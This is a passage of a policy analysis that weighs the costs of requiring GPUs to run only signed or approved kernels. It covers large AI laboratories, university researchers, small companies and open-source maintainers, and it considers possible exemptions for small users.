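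Anthropic says its controls on code changes did not significantly slow its engineers, partly because its model Claude helps review routine changes. It gives no measurements, and these controls cover source code and staff devices, not GPU kernels. Even so, a company with such controls could probably add an automatic kernel-signing server without much trouble, so delegated signing would suit it well.

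Per-binary approval would hurt a large laboratory most. At the lowest salary in OpenAI's advertisement, \$100 pays for about 47 minutes of an engineer's time, before overheads. That is very little time to review a kernel like the 10,200-line attention kernel in *Ask, Don't Equip*. The laboratory's \$100 million in fees would pay for about 375 such engineers, but the authority would be hiring them from the same small pool of experts as the laboratories.

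### What an outside approver could learn

Per-binary approval would also force laboratories to show unpublished work to outsiders. A skilled reader can often work out a method from a compiled kernel, which reveals its number format, its block sizes and which operations it fuses, and source code reveals more. If a laboratory submitted several hundred versions of a 4-bit attention kernel, an approver could guess that its next model would use 4-bit attention without reading any of them closely.

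*One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, a 2023 forum post, proposes that GPUs work only with signed drivers and periodic permission from a regulator. It deliberately stops short of requiring signed or allowlisted kernels. Its author expected that automatic reports of all the code a company runs would meet "a lot of resistance, security concerns, and practical difficulties", and thought unannounced inspections would be both stronger and easier to agree on.

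The expected loss from leaks depends on who approves the kernels. If a new kernel saved a laboratory 10% of a \$2 billion yearly bill for running its models, and a rival copied it six months early, the laboratory would keep the saving but lose an advantage worth about \$100 million. With a trusted domestic regulator and a 5% chance of a leak, the expected loss is \$5 million. If the approver works for a rival state, the laboratory may assume that its methods will leak, which makes the expected loss the full \$100 million. These inputs are also assumptions, but under them losses from leaks could range from a small fraction of the review fees to as much as the fees.

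Petrie and Aarne think that trusted intermediaries such as cloud companies could verify AI chip use under domestic regulation, but that the parties to an international agreement may not have an intermediary they all trust with that much access.

An approver would also have to protect an archive of every lab's newest kernels. Anthropic requires companies that host its models to match its own controls, including multi-party code review, audit logs and penetration testing. It would presumably want the same from a regulator that held its code.

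Laboratories that publish their kernels would lose less from disclosure than those that keep them secret. DeepSeek published its matrix-multiplication and attention kernels, so early disclosure would take away only its head start before a release. Nvidia has kept cuDNN closed, and a company with that policy would have to disclose code it never meant to share. Three arrangements would each avoid most of this problem: an automatic check inside the laboratory, a proof like Panoff and colleagues' that a design has passed the checks, or a record-only rule under which the code stays on site until an inspector asks for it. An approver could also sign fingerprints without seeing the kernels, but then it would know nothing about the code it was approving.

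### University researchers

Academic AI research uses few GPUs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied papers from eight leading conferences and surveyed 229 first authors. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. The median project in the survey had four contributors and lasted 123 days. Papers may understate their GPU use, because 46% of the surveyed authors whose answers could be compared with their papers said they had used more GPUs than reported.

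*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

The kernels that university researchers compile mostly come from torch.compile, with a few copied from other projects. Hao and colleagues classed 47% of the papers as work on algorithms, which includes new architectures and training methods. That is a very loose upper limit on the share that might need a new kernel, since most new training methods don't need one. Only 1.5% of the papers presented software tools.

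Time could be a bigger problem than fees. A two-week approval would take up 11% of a 123-day project, and three rounds would take a third. Few research groups have compliance staff, so a student or professor would have to prepare the submissions. Allen and Taufer say that researchers at institutions with little administrative support already do more of this work themselves. They also report that the US National Science Foundation's funding rate for proposals fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 financial year, so researchers were already writing more proposals for each grant.

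In a survey of more than 400 AI researchers by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, more respondents said talent limited their choice of projects than said computing power did. If that still holds, a rule that took up skilled people's time could do more harm than one that made kernels slightly slower. The survey is old, though, and computing power may now be a tighter limit.

Per-binary approval would hurt university researchers most. Delegated signing would be manageable if the university's computing centre held the key and signed automatically.

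AI research would lose a good deal if small groups slowed down. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,921 papers from three conferences on language processing. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail, the fifth with the most powerful hardware had 84–90% of the GPU capability but 27–32% of the citations. Citations are a rough measure of influence, and many papers don't report their GPUs, but much of the influential work clearly came from groups with modest hardware.

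### Small companies

A company that adapts open models for customers probably runs vLLM or similar software, with kernels that other people wrote. An allowlist would affect it little, as long as somebody kept the list up to date. A company that sells faster model-serving would be affected much more, because its new kernels are its product. An allowlist would stop it from launching until the next edition of the list, and per-binary approval would require it to show its kernels to an outsider before earning any money from them.

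Most small companies would find delegated signing the more awkward arrangement for everyday work. Signing is easy, as the one-person tool from null program showed for Windows programs. Qualifying for a key is harder, because a company of 15 people may have no security staff to write policies and answer an auditor's questions. The \$100,000 in the example is less than half of OpenAI's lowest rate for a kernel engineer, but a company that size might have to give up a hire to pay it.

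Small chip companies would also need an approved compiler before customers could run anything on their chips. The 2023 post speculates that Nvidia might welcome fairly onerous rules, and even push for harder forms of verification, because smaller competitors would struggle to meet them. However, Nvidia has publicly opposed controls that could disable its chips remotely. Whatever Nvidia's intentions, a large chip company would have an advantage because it can spread the cost of one approved compiler over millions of chips.

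### Open-source maintainers

The people who maintain free AI software often write kernels for everyone else, and many have no compute budget against which to measure the cost. Their projects are large. Ringlein and colleagues counted 51,000 lines of code in FlashInfer, and flash_attn is larger still. Getting competitive speed from flash_attn on AMD's MI250 required manual changes to more than 40% of the original code.

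The number of binaries grows with every chip a project supports. Suppose that each of vLLM's 57 Triton kernels needs four variants on each of six kinds of chip:

$$57 \times 4 \times 6 = 1{,}368 \text{ binaries per release.}$$

If the project released a new version every month and a compiler update changed all the binaries each time, it would need about 16,400 approvals a year, which would cost about \$1.6 million at \$100 each. Many releases would leave most kernels unchanged, so the actual cost could be much lower. But the maintainers would have to pay for every chip they supported, and they would probably drop the least popular ones first.

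A signing or allowlisting requirement would hurt users of chips from AMD and smaller companies. An authority would need reviewers who could read each maker's machine code, and it would probably start with Nvidia's because most AI researchers use Nvidia chips. Microsoft's shader-signing file had no macOS version, which shows how easily a signing scheme can leave out less common systems. Trusted-compiler signing would suit projects that write portable Triton code, but only if the authority approved the compiler's output for each maker's chips, because Triton produces different machine code for Nvidia's, AMD's and Meta's.

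Delegated signing is a poor fit for open-source projects. Some have no legal organisation that could hold a key, and they accept code from strangers. A maintainer who signed a contributor's kernel would be vouching for it personally. Most projects would be better off publishing source code and letting users compile and sign it, but users without a key would still need someone to sign it for them.

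### Could a rule spare small users?

Supporters of chip controls often say that small users would hardly be affected. The 2023 post contrasts a company that owns 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips with one that owns 140,000, and says "you can probably skip the audit" for the smaller one. Its author thought it unlikely that any small research group would ever encounter the system.

The comparison is partly justified. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If H100s achieve 40% of that in practice, 16 of them would do about $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations in a year, or 2% of the $10^{25}$ threshold above which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties. The larger company could reach that level in about two days.

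But the post was about audits, and an inspector can decide not to visit a small owner. A signature check built into the chip or its driver would run on every machine by default, and small owners would also need the permission signal described in the post. To exempt a small owner, the manufacturer or regulator would have to issue an exemption for particular chips, and the owner would have to prove that it was small. Someone would also have to stop a large company from dividing 140,000 chips among 8,750 owners of 16 each. The post relies on records of who owns each chip, and on audits of suspicious cases, to prevent this.

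Who bears the cost depends as much on what a threshold measures as on how high it is set. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes university clusters as shared, centrally managed machines that serve researchers in many fields. Texas A&M was investing \$45 million in one with 760 GPUs, which 190 people could use at once at four GPUs each. A threshold of 500 GPUs per site would cover all 190, although none of them would be running a large job. A threshold based on the size of each training run would probably cover none of them, because the whole cluster would take about a year to do $10^{25}$ operations on the same assumptions.

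Any fixed limit on hardware would also apply to more people over time. Chen and colleagues found that the median GPU capability reported in language-processing papers rose from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025. If that growth continued, the median would reach a limit set at ten times its 2025 level in less than five years.

A threshold could instead depend on the model. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a 2026 forum post, suggests that GPUs refuse to load models without a safety certificate. The author asks whether this would "stymie research and innocent tinkering" and suggests limiting the requirement to models at or above Anthropic's ASL-3.

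That concession is harder to apply to kernels, since the same matrix-multiplication kernel can run in a harmless model and a dangerous one. The chip would need information about which model a kernel was running in and how capable that model was. Small users might not avoid the requirement either. The main risk described in the post is that openly released models are close behind the best closed ones, and a research group can modify a powerful open model with far fewer GPUs than its developer needed to train it. Hao and colleagues found that researchers used the open LLaMA models most, and that 36% of the papers they studied concerned adapting or analysing models after their initial training. Researchers who study how to make powerful open models safer would be among the first to need certificates.

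Another way to protect small users would be a developer mode that runs unsigned kernels. In *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), an NSF workshop report, David Bau of Northeastern University explains that people in his lab develop new methods on personal workstations with about one GPU each, then move to shared university machines for larger experiments. Developer mode would work well on the workstations, but using it on the shared machines would depend on their administrators, who might refuse to turn off a security check for hundreds of users. The same report includes a complaint that researchers lack the administrator rights needed to customise their development environment.

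An allowance for unsigned kernels could help academics if it were the same size for every user. If it were a fixed percentage of each user's GPU time, a large laboratory would get thousands of times more unsigned time than a student. An allowance of 3,000 GPU-hours a month would let anyone run unsigned kernels on four GPUs around the clock, which is as many as the typical academic has. For a laboratory with 100,000 GPUs, it would cover about 0.004% of the month's computing. The regulator would need to check identities, because someone with 1,000 false accounts could run unapproved kernels on 4,000 GPUs.

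Cloud companies could also sign kernels for their customers, perhaps by compiling them on a trusted service. The 2023 post suggests identity checks for cloud customers whose requests exceed a threshold, and a provider that already ran these checks could automatically sign the other customers' kernels. Signing by cloud companies would also spread the fixed cost. If 1,000 customers shared \$100,000, each would pay \$100.

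This would not help the 85% of academics in Allen and Taufer's figures who have no cloud budget. It might not suit start-ups either, because several of the largest cloud companies also develop AI models and would be handling their competitors' kernels.

A university cluster could sign kernels for its own researchers. If this cost \$100,000, it would come to about \$526 for each of Texas A&M's 190 simultaneous users, but \$12,500 per user on a cluster with 32 GPUs and eight simultaneous users. GPU capacity is often concentrated in a few institutions, so the high cost per user would fall mainly on the others. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports that four institutions have about 74% of the GPU capacity owned by the country's research institutions. A national service could sign for smaller institutions. In September 2026 the NSF awarded \$35 million for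 a centre to run the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing, so the centre could be designed to include a signing service from the start.

Students who depend on shared clusters would still be affected under most of these arrangements. Many already need permission to use them. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) identified 87 academic clusters, of which 12 generally require a peer-reviewed proposal and 10 are open only to particular research groups. Only 9 grant access on a simple request. A student with a few months to write a thesis could use up much of that time getting access to a cluster, and would then need its staff to approve or sign her kernels.

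Exemptions for small users would also fail to protect the maintainers whose code large laboratories run. A volunteer with one GPU might never need a signature for her own work. But if a laboratory above the threshold used her attention kernel, it would need an approved version, and would probably ask her for reproducible builds, documentation for the reviewers and advance notice of changes. The laboratory could do this work itself under delegated signing. Under per-binary approval, it could not use any of her bug fixes until that fix was approved, and she might have to maintain both an approved version and a current one.
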